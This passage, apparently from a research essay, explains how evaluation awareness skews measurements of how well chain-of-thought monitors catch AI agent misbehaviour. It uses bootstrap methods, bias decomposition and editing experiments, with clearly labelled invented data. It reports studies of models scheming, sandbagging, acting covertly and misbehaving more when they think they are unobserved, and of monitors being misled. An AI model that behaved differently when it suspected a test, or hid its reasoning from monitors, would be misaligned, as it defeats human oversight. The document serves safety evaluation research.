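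A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some tests. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of school mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters made the standard errors 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. On two reading tests with several questions per passage, they were 1.10 and 3.05 times as large, so developers should estimate the correlation from their own data.

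The interval would be narrower if the same number of misbehaving transcripts were spread across more scenarios. With an average of four per scenario instead of ten, the design effect would be 1.9 and the interval would be about 18 to 42 points. However, the correlation is uncertain because there are only 12 scenarios. Anglin recommends a further correction for the number of clusters, which would widen the 13-to-47-point interval to about 12 to 48 points.

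Running the same scenarios more often adds little information. At a correlation of 0.3, 12 scenarios can never provide more information than 40 independent transcripts, however often they are run. Going from 10 to 20 runs per scenario raises the effective number of transcripts in the aware group from 32 to 36, while doubling the number of scenarios instead raises it to 65.

### The hierarchical bootstrap

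Real data rarely come in equal clusters. The same scenario may produce both aware and unaware runs, and the number of misbehaving runs varies from one scenario to the next. OpenAI handles this kind of data with a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data at two levels. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, follow OpenAI's approach and set out the steps. Adapted to the recall gap in the invented data, they are:

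1. Draw 200 scenarios at random from the 200 in the test, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each scenario drawn, draw ten of its runs, again with replacement.
3. Calculate recall on the misbehaving transcripts in each label group and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat many times. Bürger and colleagues use 10,000 repetitions.

The standard deviation of the resulting gaps is the standard error, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval. Both recall figures should come from the same draw, because a scenario that is easy for the monitor in both aware and unaware runs raises both figures, and its effect partly cancels in the difference.

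Any rule for excluding data has to be reapplied each time the data are resampled, because a borderline case may qualify in some draws and not in others. Some draws may contain too few misbehaving aware transcripts to calculate recall. Bürger and colleagues discard unusable draws but count them, and don't report a score if they exceed 10% of the total. This rule is sensible for awareness comparisons too, since recall that often can't be calculated after resampling must depend on a handful of scenarios.

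A simpler version, the cluster bootstrap, draws scenarios but keeps all the runs of each one, and it can give intervals that are too narrow. In one of Anglin's simulations, with 20 people who each wrote about 30 texts, the 95% interval contained the true value 91.7% of the time with the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% with the hierarchical version. With only about three texts per person, the hierarchical interval was somewhat too wide. *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience* (2020) found error bars about 1.4 times as large as necessary when the data were independent. For a safety measurement, an interval that is too wide is probably better than one that is too narrow.

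None of these methods corrects for choosing which result to report. OpenAI's suite has 24 environments, and a developer may be tempted to report the gap only where it looks large. Even if none of the environments had a true gap, the largest of the 24 estimates would be about 17 points on average if each had a standard error of 8.5 points, as in the clustered example. Bürger and colleagues avoid a similar problem by using one batch of samples to decide which cases to include and a fresh batch to calculate the score.

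Guan and colleagues describe being misled by this kind of selection. In a test of sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. By then the model was hardly sandbagging, and the score depended on cases that had passed the filter by chance. When they used one set of samples to choose cases and another to score them, too few cases qualified from about step 600 for them to report a score.

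### From the gap to the bias

The gap alone doesn't say how wrong the 71.3% is as an estimate of deployment recall. If aware transcripts made up the same share of misbehaviour in deployment as in the test, and the monitor did equally well on each group, there would be no bias however large the gap. To see what else matters, let

- a = the aware share of misbehaving transcripts
- A = the monitor's recall on aware transcripts
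- U = the monitor's recall on unaware transcripts

with a′, A′ and U′ for the same quantities in deployment. Then

measured recall = aA + (1 − a)U

deployment recall = a′A′ + (1 − a′)U′

Now imagine an intermediate case with the deployment mix of transcripts but the test's recall in each group. Overall recall would be a′A + (1 − a′)U. Subtracting this from measured recall leaves (a − a′)(A − U), and subtracting deployment recall from it leaves a′(A − A′) + (1 − a′)(U − U′). The total bias is the sum of the two:

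bias = (a − a′)(A − U) + a′(A − A′) + (1 − a′)(U − U′)

The product (a − a′)(A − U) is the composition bias, which arises because aware transcripts make up a different share of misbehaving transcripts in the test than in deployment. The rest is the within-group bias, which arises because the monitor's recall differs between test and deployment even among transcripts with the same label.

A developer can calculate the composition bias from test data and one outside figure, the aware share of misbehaviour in deployment. If that share is 5%, the composition bias is (0.375 − 0.05) × 30 = 9.75 points. Deployment recall is then 61.5%, assuming there is no within-group bias.

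Even without the outside figure for the deployment share, the test data limit how large the composition bias can be. The deployment share must be between 0% and 100%, so the bias in the invented data is between −18.75 and +11.25 points, apart from sampling error. If the deployment share is 5% and the gap is anywhere in the clustered interval of 13 to 47 points, the bias is between about 4 and 15 points. A developer who mistakenly used the aware share of all test transcripts, 60%, would calculate 16.5 points instead of 9.75.

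Test data isn't enough to calculate the within-group bias, because that bias depends on A′ and U′, the monitor's recall on real misbehaviour. It could easily be as large as the composition bias. Suppose deployment recall on aware transcripts is 90%, as in the test, but recall on unaware ones is 50% instead of 60%, perhaps because real misbehaviour is less blatant than the staged kind. The within-group bias is then 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 points, and the total bias is 19.25 points. If recall on unaware transcripts is 70% instead, the within-group bias is −9.5 points and almost cancels out the composition bias.

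Missed labels can also cause within-group bias, because aware transcripts missed in the test end up in the group labelled unaware. Deployment may have few aware transcripts to miss, so they would make up a smaller share of that group, and the monitor's recall on it could differ.

The identity also works for specificity, with the shares taken among clean transcripts. Of the clean test transcripts, 64.3% are labeled aware, and the monitor's specificity is 3 points lower on them. If the deployment share is again 5%, the test understates specificity by 1.8 points, so the deployment figure is 97.9%. G-mean² is the product of recall and specificity and has no equally simple identity, so a developer should adjust the two separately and then multiply them. Here that gives 0.60, compared with the measured 0.68.

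### Other differences that could produce the gap

Aware and unaware transcripts may differ in many ways besides awareness, including the length of the reasoning. In its original study, OpenAI found that monitorability generally improves with longer chains of thought, and Guan and colleagues plot g-mean² against reasoning length rather than report a single number for each model. A longer chain of thought gives the monitor more reasoning to examine. It also gives the model more room to remark that the scenario looks like a test, and the awareness judge more chances to find such a remark.

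Suppose the developer splits the 320 misbehaving transcripts in the invented data by the length of their reasoning:

| Invented data set | Labelled aware: caught | Recall | Labelled unaware: caught | Recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning | 103 of 110 | 93.6% | 56 of 60 | 93.3% | 0.3 points |
| Short reasoning | 5 of 10 | 50.0% | 64 of 140 | 45.7% | 4.3 points |
| All misbehaving | 108 of 120 | 90.0% | 120 of 200 | 60.0% | 30 points |

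The monitor's recall is nearly the same for aware and unaware transcripts of similar length. It catches over 93% of misbehaviour when the reasoning is long and less than half when it is short. Overall recall is higher in the aware group because 92% of its misbehaving transcripts have long reasoning, compared with 30% in the unaware group.

The split doesn't show that the remaining gap is zero. Only ten short transcripts are labelled aware, and the Wilson interval for the monitor's recall on them runs from 24% to 76%. Combining the two gaps, with more weight on the comparison that has more transcripts, gives a gap of about 1 point. Its 95% interval runs from −8 to 10 points if the transcripts are independent, and from about −16 to 18 points with the design effect of 3.7.

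The table also doesn't show whether awareness affects recall. Complicated tasks may produce both longer reasoning and more suspicion, in which case awareness might have no effect on recall. But suspecting a test may itself cause a model to write more, as it considers what the testers want. Awareness would then raise recall by lengthening the reasoning, and comparing transcripts of equal length would hide that effect. Both explanations fit the counts, so a developer needs an experiment to tell them apart.

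They can also lead to very different estimates of the bias. Suppose again that 5% of misbehaving transcripts in deployment are aware, but that 53% of both aware and unaware transcripts have long reasoning, the same overall proportion as in the test. If the monitor does as well as in the test on each combination of label and length, deployment recall is about 71%, very close to the measured 71.3%. The composition bias is still 9.75 points, but a within-group bias of about −9.6 points offsets it, because unaware transcripts more often have long reasoning in deployment than in the test. A developer who adjusted only for awareness would report 61.5%, which is less accurate than the unadjusted figure.

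Task difficulty needs checking as well as length. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that harder tasks were consistently less monitorable, so if hard tasks also prompt longer reasoning, difficulty and length have opposite effects on monitorability. Long reasoning can also omit relevant facts. Bürger and colleagues gave models a medical diagnosis task and looked at correct answers that the model could not have reached without reasoning first. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of these answers, but the reasoning almost never mentioned this influence.

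Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, provide a real example of a third factor, the location of a cue, that is linked to both awareness and openness. They planted cues about a user's preferences, such as political leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They then measured how often models stated in their reasoning that they were tailoring the answer, counting only cases where the models followed the preference. All 15 models did so more often when the cue was in the user's message. Stated awareness was also more common there. When the message spelled out the preference, it reached 14.1% for Kimi K2.6 and 12.6% for Inkling, two large open-weight models. Pooling the two kinds of prompt could therefore make aware transcripts look more open, even if awareness had no effect on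 openness.

Where possible, a developer should therefore compare aware and unaware runs of the same scenario. This holds constant the task, its difficulty and where any cue appears, but still captures any effect of awareness on the length of the reasoning. The comparison only works for scenarios in which the agent misbehaved in both kinds of run, and there may be few of these. The developer can still use the remaining scenarios by grouping them by features fixed before the run, such as task type.

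No one seems to have published a monitor's recall separately for aware and unaware transcripts, although the figures could be in the appendix of a long system card. The 30-point gap in the invented data is therefore not a typical value, and a real gap could be much smaller or in the opposite direction. Gema and colleagues come closest to measuring it. They labelled transcripts for awareness and ran two monitors, but they left aware transcripts out of most of their disclosure rates and ran the monitors on aware and unaware transcripts together. It may be possible to calculate recall for each group from their released results. But on 11 of the 15 models, stated awareness stayed below 5% in every condition, so recall on the few aware transcripts would have a wide interval.

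## Testing whether awareness causes the difference in recall

In the invented data set, the monitor catches 90% of the misbehaviour in transcripts labelled aware and 60% in those labelled unaware. Awareness may have nothing to do with this, since the aware transcripts also tend to have longer reasoning. If awareness does contribute, it could do so in three ways:

- It changes whether the model misbehaves. The misbehaviour that remains in aware runs may be easier to catch, even if the model writes about each act exactly as it otherwise would.
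- It changes how the model writes about misbehaving, for example by making it state its plans more openly.
- It changes neither of these, but leaves a phrase such as "this looks like a test" in the transcript, and the monitor reacts to the phrase.

These causes have different consequences for deployment. If the monitor is reacting to a phrase, its recall will drop wherever the model doesn't write that phrase, but changing the monitor's instructions may fix this. If the model describes its plans more openly when it suspects a test, the evidence will be missing from deployment transcripts, and changing the instructions won't recover it. If awareness deters the misbehaviour that is hardest to catch, deployment will contain more of it than the test did. These causes may all operate at once, so each needs its own test.

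### Comparing runs of the same prompt

The invented agent misbehaves in 10% of the runs labelled aware and 25% of those labelled unaware. Suppose awareness accounts for this whole difference and has no other effect. Without awareness, the 1,200 aware runs would have included 300 cases of misbehaviour, and at 60% recall the monitor would have caught 180 and missed 120. They actually included 120 cases, of which the monitor caught 108 and missed 12. Awareness must therefore have prevented 72 of the 180 cases the monitor would have caught (40%) and 108 of the 120 it would have missed (90%). This would raise recall from 60% to 90% without making any transcript easier to read.

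That pattern is lopsided but possible. A model might cheat openly on a task it can't finish any other way, whether or not it suspects it's being tested, but abandon a hidden shortcut if it thinks someone is checking.

Comparing aware and unaware runs of the same scenario, as suggested for recall, can also help show whether awareness affects misbehaviour. Suppose 40 of the 200 invented scenarios each produce five aware and five unaware runs, giving 200 runs of each kind. If the agent misbehaves in 20 of the aware runs and 50 of the unaware ones, differences between scenarios can't explain the gap. If it misbehaves in 45 aware runs and 50 unaware ones, most of the original difference in misbehaviour came from the mix of scenarios.

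The recall comparison would be imprecise. With 20 misbehaving transcripts in one group and 50 in the other, a 30-point gap would have a 95% interval of about 11 to 49 points, even if all the runs were independent. Scenarios that produce enough of both aware and unaware runs may also be scarce. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* cites work by Aranguri suggesting that the prompt largely determines how likely a model is to mention a test, before the model has written any reasoning. If so, many prompts may produce almost only aware runs or almost only unaware ones.

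Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared eight open-weight models' answers to the same prompts between runs whose reasoning mentioned an evaluation and runs whose reasoning did not. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They ran each prompt ten times and took the most common answer in each group of runs. Pooled across models, the share of answers in any category differed between the two groups by at most 3.7 percentage points, and the differences were mainly on the safety benchmark.

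Runs of the same prompt can still differ in more than awareness. An agent that happens to open a file full of placeholder names may become suspicious and also find less worth tampering with. A developer can avoid this problem by telling the agent, in the prompts of randomly chosen runs, that it is being tested.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models' estimates leaned towards the side of the threshold that helped the good cause, although the user had asked for the most accurate figure. In the few models with enough aware runs to compare, the bias was somewhat lower in those runs. The bias fell much further when the prompt began by telling models that it was part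 of an evaluation of their behaviour, dropping almost to zero in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting and becoming negative in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Betley and colleagues infer that unstated awareness probably didn't cause the original bias, because a model that already knew it was in a test would have had no reason to react to the note. This is reasonable evidence against full awareness but weaker evidence against a vague suspicion, since the note also told the model that its behaviour was being tested.

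Adding a line to the prompt is a good way to test whether awareness changes behaviour, but a poor way to test whether it changes recall. The line may change both what the model does and what it writes, and if it works as well as it did on Opus 4.7, there will be almost no misbehaviour left for a monitor to catch. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that removing metacognitive instructions, which ask a model to reflect on its own thinking, eliminated awareness even in capable models. But removing those instructions may also make a model write less about its plans, which would affect recall independently of awareness.

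### Changing awareness in the middle of a run

To test whether awareness changes how the model writes, a developer can edit the reasoning partway through a run and let the model continue:

1. Cut an unaware run at the end of a sentence, before the model misbehaves.
2. In one copy, add a sentence in which the model remarks that this looks like a test. In another, add an unrelated remark of similar length.
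3. Let the model continue each copy many times, and label each continuation as misbehaving or clean.
4. Delete the added sentences and any later remarks about testing, then compare the monitor's recall on the two sets of misbehaving continuations.

The unrelated remark is needed because any interruption might change what the model does next. The deletions in the last step keep the monitor from reacting to the remarks themselves.

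The developer can also cut an aware run just before its first mention of a test and generate new continuations until the model finishes without mentioning a test. For the control, the developer cuts the run just after that first mention.

Either version can produce misleading results if awareness also deters misbehaviour. Suppose the model misbehaves in 25 of 100 continuations with the unrelated remark, and the monitor catches 15. With the awareness remark, it misbehaves in 20 of 100, and the monitor catches 18. Recall rises from 60% to 90%, but part of the rise may be because the five cases that awareness prevented were among the hardest to catch.

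The developer can bound this effect by assuming that awareness never causes misbehaviour that wouldn't have happened otherwise. The 20 cases in the aware set then correspond to 20 of the 25 in the control set, and awareness prevented the other five. If the monitor missed all five of those in the control set, it caught 15 of the remaining 20, or 75%. If it caught all five, it caught 10 of the remaining 20, or 50%. Apart from sampling error, awareness therefore raised recall by 15 to 40 points on the misbehaviour it didn't prevent.

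These limits widen quickly as awareness deters more misbehaviour. If the model misbehaved in only 10 of the 100 aware continuations and the monitor caught nine, the monitor could have caught all 10 of the corresponding control cases or missed them all. The effect of awareness on recall could then be anywhere from −10 to +90 points. The experiment is informative about how awareness affects what the model writes only when awareness has little effect on misbehaviour.

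A developer can avoid this problem by cutting the run off after the misbehaviour, for example after the agent deletes the logs but before it reports on its work. Both copies then contain the same act. Comparing them shows whether awareness changes what the model writes about the act afterwards, but not whether it would have changed the earlier planning.

Researchers have used similar edits to study behaviour. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments with Apollo Research on covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed evaluation awareness from the reasoning and less common when they added it. They also trained OpenAI's o3 not to scheme, which cut its rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. But the training made models more aware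 of being tested, so some of that improvement may not carry over to deployment.

In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo pointed to a similar result from Anthropic. Anthropic had used steering, which changes a model's activations as it runs, to weaken features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it was being evaluated, and it misbehaved more.

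Later results have been mixed. *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (Aranguri and Bloom, 2026) found that stated awareness caused Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, to refuse more often on the FORTRESS safety benchmark, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*.

Knecht and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they edited the reasoning of their eight models. They measured the change in answers with Cohen's ω, an effect size for which 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium. Adding a sentence expressing evaluation awareness, about a third of the way through the reasoning, had an effect of at most 0.06 on any benchmark compared with adding an unrelated remark. Removing statements of awareness that the models had written themselves had an effect of at most 0.12.

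On the political benchmark, an awareness sentence at the start of the reasoning moved answers 11.3 percentage points towards taking no position, an effect size of 0.27. The same kind of sentence a third of the way through had an effect size of 0.01, possibly because the models had largely settled on an answer by then. A developer who adds an awareness sentence late in a run could therefore find no effect, even if adding it at the start would have changed the whole transcript.

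### Why the experiments disagree

Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Knecht and colleagues also included Kimi K2.5 among their eight models. Adding awareness partway through its reasoning barely changed its answers on their safety benchmark, whereas Aranguri and Bloom found an effect on FORTRESS. The benchmark or the method of changing awareness must also contribute to the disagreement.

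One likely reason is that the models in the study by Knecht and colleagues rarely gave unsafe or misaligned answers, so awareness could hardly have made them much safer. OpenAI and Apollo used scenarios built to bring out covert actions, where there was more misbehaviour to prevent.

Averages can also hide effects that differ between models. When Knecht and colleagues added awareness sentences on the political benchmark, GPT-OSS-120b moved 26.1 points towards left-leaning answers. Other models whose answers changed moved towards taking no position, so the changes partly cancelled out in the pooled results. On the safety benchmark, most of the effect came from Qwen3-32B.

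The model's belief about the purpose of the test may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separated remarks by Qwen3-32B that the user was testing its ability from remarks that the user was testing its boundaries. On FORTRESS, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability. An experiment that adds a generic sentence about a test may produce a mixture of the two beliefs. The result also casts doubt on the assumption behind the limits above, because a model that thinks its ability is being tested may misbehave when it otherwise wouldn't.

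Deleting the words that express awareness may also leave the awareness itself in place. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to write Python type hints more often in what looked like tests than in what looked like real use. They then regenerated the reasoning until their detector found no mention of evaluation. The use of type hints was still 7.0% higher in tests in their main model, and 65.3% higher in a smaller replication with another model. When Knecht and colleagues cut out expressions of awareness, the models often wrote them again, and many runs reached the limit of 20 attempts. A small effect from removing the words is therefore weak evidence that awareness itself has a small effect.

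Steering can affect awareness that the model doesn't state, but it may also change other things. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and other sentences from the same reasoning. They then held each of those neurons at its average activity in the other sentences. Holding 5,000 neurons this way nearly eliminated stated awareness, and holding more also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

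Changing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4% even on questions where the model mentioned no test with or without the intervention. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then estimated how much each source contributed to the overall fall in refusals. The loss of awareness text accounted for 4 to 10% of the fall, with confidence intervals that included zero. About half came from a direct effect on refusal, because the same neurons also contribute to the activity that makes the model refuse. The remaining 39 to 47% is an upper limit on the contribution of unstated awareness, since it includes any other internal changes. A developer who steered a model away from awareness and found more misbehaviour could easily attribute the increase to reduced awareness, even if the steering had caused it in another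 way.

Steering can also damage the transcript. When *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* applied strong steering to Qwen3-32B, the model sometimes returned nothing. A monitor's recall on broken or empty reasoning is weak evidence of its recall on normal transcripts.

These experiments all measured behaviour, such as how often models refused, acted covertly or gave biased answers. None compared a monitor's recall with and without awareness. Awareness could change how much of its misbehaviour a model writes down without changing how often it misbehaves. It could also halve the rate of misbehaviour without changing recall, if it prevented obvious and subtle cases in equal proportion.

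The closest evidence on writing comes from Gema and colleagues. Their models were more open about a preference cue when it was in the user's message, and they also stated awareness more often in that case. The difference in openness remained after the transcripts labelled aware were excluded, so awareness did not explain it, although labelling errors and selection could have affected the result. Even for cues in the user's message, stated awareness averaged only 2.7%, so the finding is hard to apply to a test in which models state awareness in most transcripts.

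Awareness of being evaluated might also make reasoning less informative. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a 2026 finding that this awareness slightly increases models' control over their written reasoning.

### Deleting awareness sentences from finished transcripts

The remaining possibility is that the monitor reacts to the awareness sentences themselves. A developer can test this by deleting those sentences from finished transcripts and running the monitor again. The agent's actions and the rest of its reasoning stay the same, so any systematic change in the monitor's verdicts comes from the edit. No one seems to have published this test for awareness sentences.

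Researchers have made similar edits for other purposes. Betley and colleagues replaced every number in the reasoning with an X before the monitor read it, because a monitor that could see the estimate and the threshold could simply compare them.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) suggests that monitors react to more than the reasoning they are judging. Seven monitors checked solutions to physics problems for errors, and each solution came with a certificate stating the supposed correct answer. Only the certificate changed between conditions, while the reasoning stayed the same. Monitors flagged wrong solutions 66 percentage points less often when the certificate matched the solution's wrong answer instead of the true one. They flagged sound solutions 58 points more often when a false certificate contradicted them, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases they blamed a step inside the reasoning.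 A sentence about being tested is a much weaker cue than a supposed correct answer, so its effect could be far smaller.

Suppose the developer deletes the awareness sentences from the 120 misbehaving transcripts labelled aware in the invented data set:

| Invented result | Caught after deletion | Missed after deletion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before deletion | 84 | 24 | 108 |
| Missed before deletion | 3 | 9 | 12 |
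| Total | 87 | 33 | 120 |

The monitor now misses 24 of the 108 cases it caught before and catches 3 of the 12 it missed. Recall falls from 90% to 72.5%, so the awareness sentences appear to account for 17.5 points of the 30-point gap between the groups. The remaining 12.5 points must have some other cause.

Because the monitor judges each transcript twice, only the 27 changed verdicts contribute to the difference. The standard error is

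√(24 + 3 − (24 − 3)² ÷ 120) ÷ 120 = 0.040

or 4.0 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 10 to 25 points if the transcripts are independent. With the earlier design effect of 3.7, the interval is about 2 to 33 points.

With the edited transcripts in place of the originals, the monitor would catch 87 + 120 = 207 of the 320 misbehaving transcripts in the whole test, which lowers recall from 71.3% to 64.7%. If deployment had the same misbehaviour but no remarks about testing, and awareness had no other effect, the measured recall of 71.3% would be 6.6 points too high.

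The developer needs two control runs before relying on these figures. The first reruns the monitor on the unedited transcripts, because a language model can give different verdicts on the same text. The second runs it on the same transcripts with unrelated sentences of similar length deleted, because any gap in the reasoning might confuse the monitor. If deleting unrelated sentences lowered the number of catches from 108 to 104, awareness sentences would account for 17 of the 21 lost catches, or 14.2 points of recall.

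The developer should also delete talk of tests from the clean transcripts, to check whether it explains the higher false alert rate in the aware group. If it does, false alerts should fall from 54 to about 22, which would match the 2% rate in the unaware group.

Some sentences show both awareness of the test and evidence of misbehaviour, such as "This is obviously fake, so I'll delete the logs." Deleting the whole sentence removes the agent's stated plan, and the monitor may miss the case for that reason alone. The developer can cut only the first half, but this takes more judgement, and a second model that rewrites the sentence may change its meaning. It is safest to report one result from deleting only the sentences that mention just the test, and another from also editing the mixed sentences.

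Deleting the agent's remarks about being tested can't undo the effects awareness had earlier in the run. If suspecting a test led the agent to explain its plan at length, that explanation remains after the remark about the test is deleted. A monitor whose recall doesn't change after the deletions may therefore still have lower recall in deployment.

### Monitors that see only actions

A monitor that sees only the agent's actions and final answer can't be influenced by signs of awareness in the reasoning or helped by more open reasoning. If its recall is also higher on aware transcripts, the misbehaviour itself is probably easier to recognise in that group. Awareness may have deterred the subtler acts, or the aware scenarios may involve more obvious misbehaviour.

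Monitors that see only the answer usually perform worse than monitors that see the reasoning. OpenAI found this across its evaluation suite, and Betley and colleagues found it in their donation task, where g-mean² was much lower for every model. The answers mostly left out the donation, even when the reasoning discussed it. Betley and colleagues did not report the scores separately for aware and unaware runs, but a developer with labelled transcripts could do so with little extra work.

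Suppose the invented developer runs an action-only monitor on the same 320 misbehaving transcripts:

| Invented data set | Labelled aware: caught | Recall | Labelled unaware: caught | Recall | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript | 108 of 120 | 90% | 120 of 200 | 60% | 30 points |
| Awareness sentences deleted | 87 of 120 | 72.5% | 120 of 200 | 60% | 12.5 points |
| Actions and answer only | 54 of 120 | 45% | 80 of 200 | 40% | 5 points |

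The action-only monitor does about equally well on both groups, with a gap of 5 points. If the transcripts are independent, the 95% interval for that gap is about −6 to 16 points. The misbehaviour may therefore be slightly easier to recognise in one group, but a difference as large as 30 points is unlikely. Most of the original gap seems to come from the reasoning, although longer reasoning on certain tasks could account for part of that gap.

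The two monitors make different errors, so subtracting 5 points from the remaining 12.5 does not show that the other 7.5 come from more open writing. A weak monitor may show only a small gap because it misses most of the subtle cases in both groups. The developer should also check that the actions contain no signs of awareness. An agent may write "dummy data for the test" in a code comment or mention the evaluation in its final answer, and an action-only monitor would see either.

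<!-- Note for the editor: S9 and S15 (the paper "Monitoring Monitorability") are not used. An earlier researcher's note marked that paper "not to be used" under any address until you confirm its use, and I found no confirmation. The figures for Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff come from the page supplied as "background only", which is neither named nor marked; please confirm that this use is acceptable. -->

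## What goes wrong when aware transcripts are discarded

A developer who can't establish why the monitor does better on aware transcripts can leave those transcripts out. In the invented data set, this removes the 120 misbehaving transcripts labelled aware. The monitor caught 120 of the remaining 200, so the developer would report a recall of 60%.

A reasonable argument for discarding aware transcripts is that the remaining ones should be more like deployment, where evaluation awareness is probably less common than in staged scenarios. The rule takes one sentence to explain and produces a single number. In the invented data, that number is lower than the pooled 71.3%, so it looks like a cautious estimate.

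Reflection, the company that developed Beam, discarded evaluation-aware transcripts in some of its safety tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes 16 scenarios that gave a model the chance to misbehave, for example by resisting a shutdown or tampering with an evaluation. Reflection ran 20 audits of each scenario. It dropped the audits that a judge rated as evaluation-aware, along with those that had an invalid setup, never reached the decision point or lacked evidence of what happened. It then calculated how often the model attempted a clear violation in the remaining audits. The published results don't appear to include the number of audits dropped for each reason.

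Discarding aware transcripts can bias the estimate. Awareness arises during the run, from the scenario and from the model's own reasoning, so discarding these transcripts also removes whatever tends to accompany awareness. Dropping transcripts at random would only make the estimate less precise.

### What else the filter removes

Dropping the aware transcripts from the invented data lowers the share of misbehaving transcripts with long reasoning from 53% to 30%, and the monitor does far better on long reasoning than on short. A small causal diagram shows how this could happen even if awareness had no effect on the monitor:

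- complicated task → longer reasoning → more evidence for the monitor → alert
- complicated task → more details that look artificial → awareness → transcript dropped
- longer reasoning → more room to mention a test → labelled aware → transcript dropped

In the causal diagram, awareness has no direct effect on whether the monitor raises an alert. Dropping aware transcripts still changes recall, because it removes many of the complicated tasks and long chains of thought that the monitor handles well.

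Discarding aware transcripts can also distort comparisons among the transcripts that remain. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*, a guide to causal diagrams, calls a variable with two separate causes a common effect, or collider. It counts restricting a sample as one way of conditioning on a variable. Conditioning on a collider can make its causes look related when they are not.

Suppose 400 misbehaving transcripts are split equally between blatant and subtle scenarios, and half of each kind have long reasoning. In both kinds of scenario, the monitor catches 90% of transcripts with long reasoning and 50% of those with short reasoning. In blatant scenarios, the model recognises the test in 80% of transcripts with long reasoning and 40% of those with short reasoning. In subtle scenarios, the figures are 40% and 10%. After the developer drops the aware transcripts, 25% of the remaining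 blatant cases have long reasoning, compared with 40% of the subtle ones. Recall is then 60% on blatant cases and 66% on subtle ones, so misbehaviour looks harder to catch in blatant scenarios, although the type of scenario doesn't affect the monitor.

*Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* distinguishes internal bias, which makes an estimate wrong for the selected sample, from net-external bias, which arises from applying a result to the wider population. The false difference between blatant and subtle scenarios is internal bias. The 60% in the invented data is correct for the transcripts that remain, and any bias comes from applying it to deployment.

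Real scenarios differ in how often they prompt awareness. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of test scenarios independently and measured how each affected stated awareness in three Claude 4.5 models. Threats to the model and conflict between its goals and people's goals had less influence than they expected. Each changed the odds of stated awareness by at most a factor of two. Other features, such as whether a person would review the model's actions, had effects of similar size.

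Even doubling the odds that a model states awareness changes the mix of scenarios. Suppose half of a developer's runs involve a goal conflict, and the model states awareness in 40% of the runs without one. Doubling the odds raises this to 57% in the runs with a goal conflict. Once the developer drops the aware runs, those with a goal conflict make up 42% of the rest instead of 50%. Goal conflict was also one of the strongest influences on misbehaviour in the same research, so the filter would remove proportionally more of the runs in which models tend to misbehave.

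Some kinds of task may lose even more. In most of Reflection's other safety tests, Beam stated awareness about as often as it did on ordinary users' prompts. It did so more often in the jailbreak tests, which are designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, because it sometimes remarked that the user was attempting a jailbreak. A filter that treated such remarks as awareness would remove the cases in which the model had recognised an attack, even though real users attempt jailbreaks too.

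### The same problem in medical tests

A medical test's sensitivity, or recall, depends on the patients in the study, a problem Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the example of a pregnancy test tried out at an antenatal clinic. Most women there are either clearly pregnant or, like the friends who came with them, very unlikely to be. The test would look better there than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy.

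In a simulated test for a condition that affects 20% of people, sensitivity was 85% when patients ranged continuously from healthy to sick, with many borderline cases, and 98% when the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, created the effect deliberately. They had 856 blood samples from a population study in a German district, and a laboratory had measured how well each one neutralised the coronavirus. They removed the 241 with intermediate values and recalculated the accuracy of several antibody tests. Sensitivity rose by about 2 percentage points for the best test and nearly 10 for a weaker one, which shrank the difference between them from about 12 points to about 4. Removing the intermediate samples therefore distorted the comparison between the two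 tests as well as their individual scores.

Discarding aware transcripts lowers recall in the invented data because most of them are easy to monitor. If suspicion made a model write less, aware transcripts would be harder to monitor, and discarding them would raise recall, just as removing borderline blood samples made the antibody tests look better by removing the hard cases. A developer therefore can't assume that discarding aware transcripts gives a conservative estimate of recall.

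### How large the error can be

Suppose 60% of the misbehaviour in the invented agent's deployment comes with long reasoning, and recall depends only on length. Combining both label groups, the monitor caught 159 of the 170 test transcripts with long reasoning (93.5%) and 69 of the 150 with short reasoning (46%). Deployment recall would then be

0.6 × 93.5% + 0.4 × 46% = 74.5%

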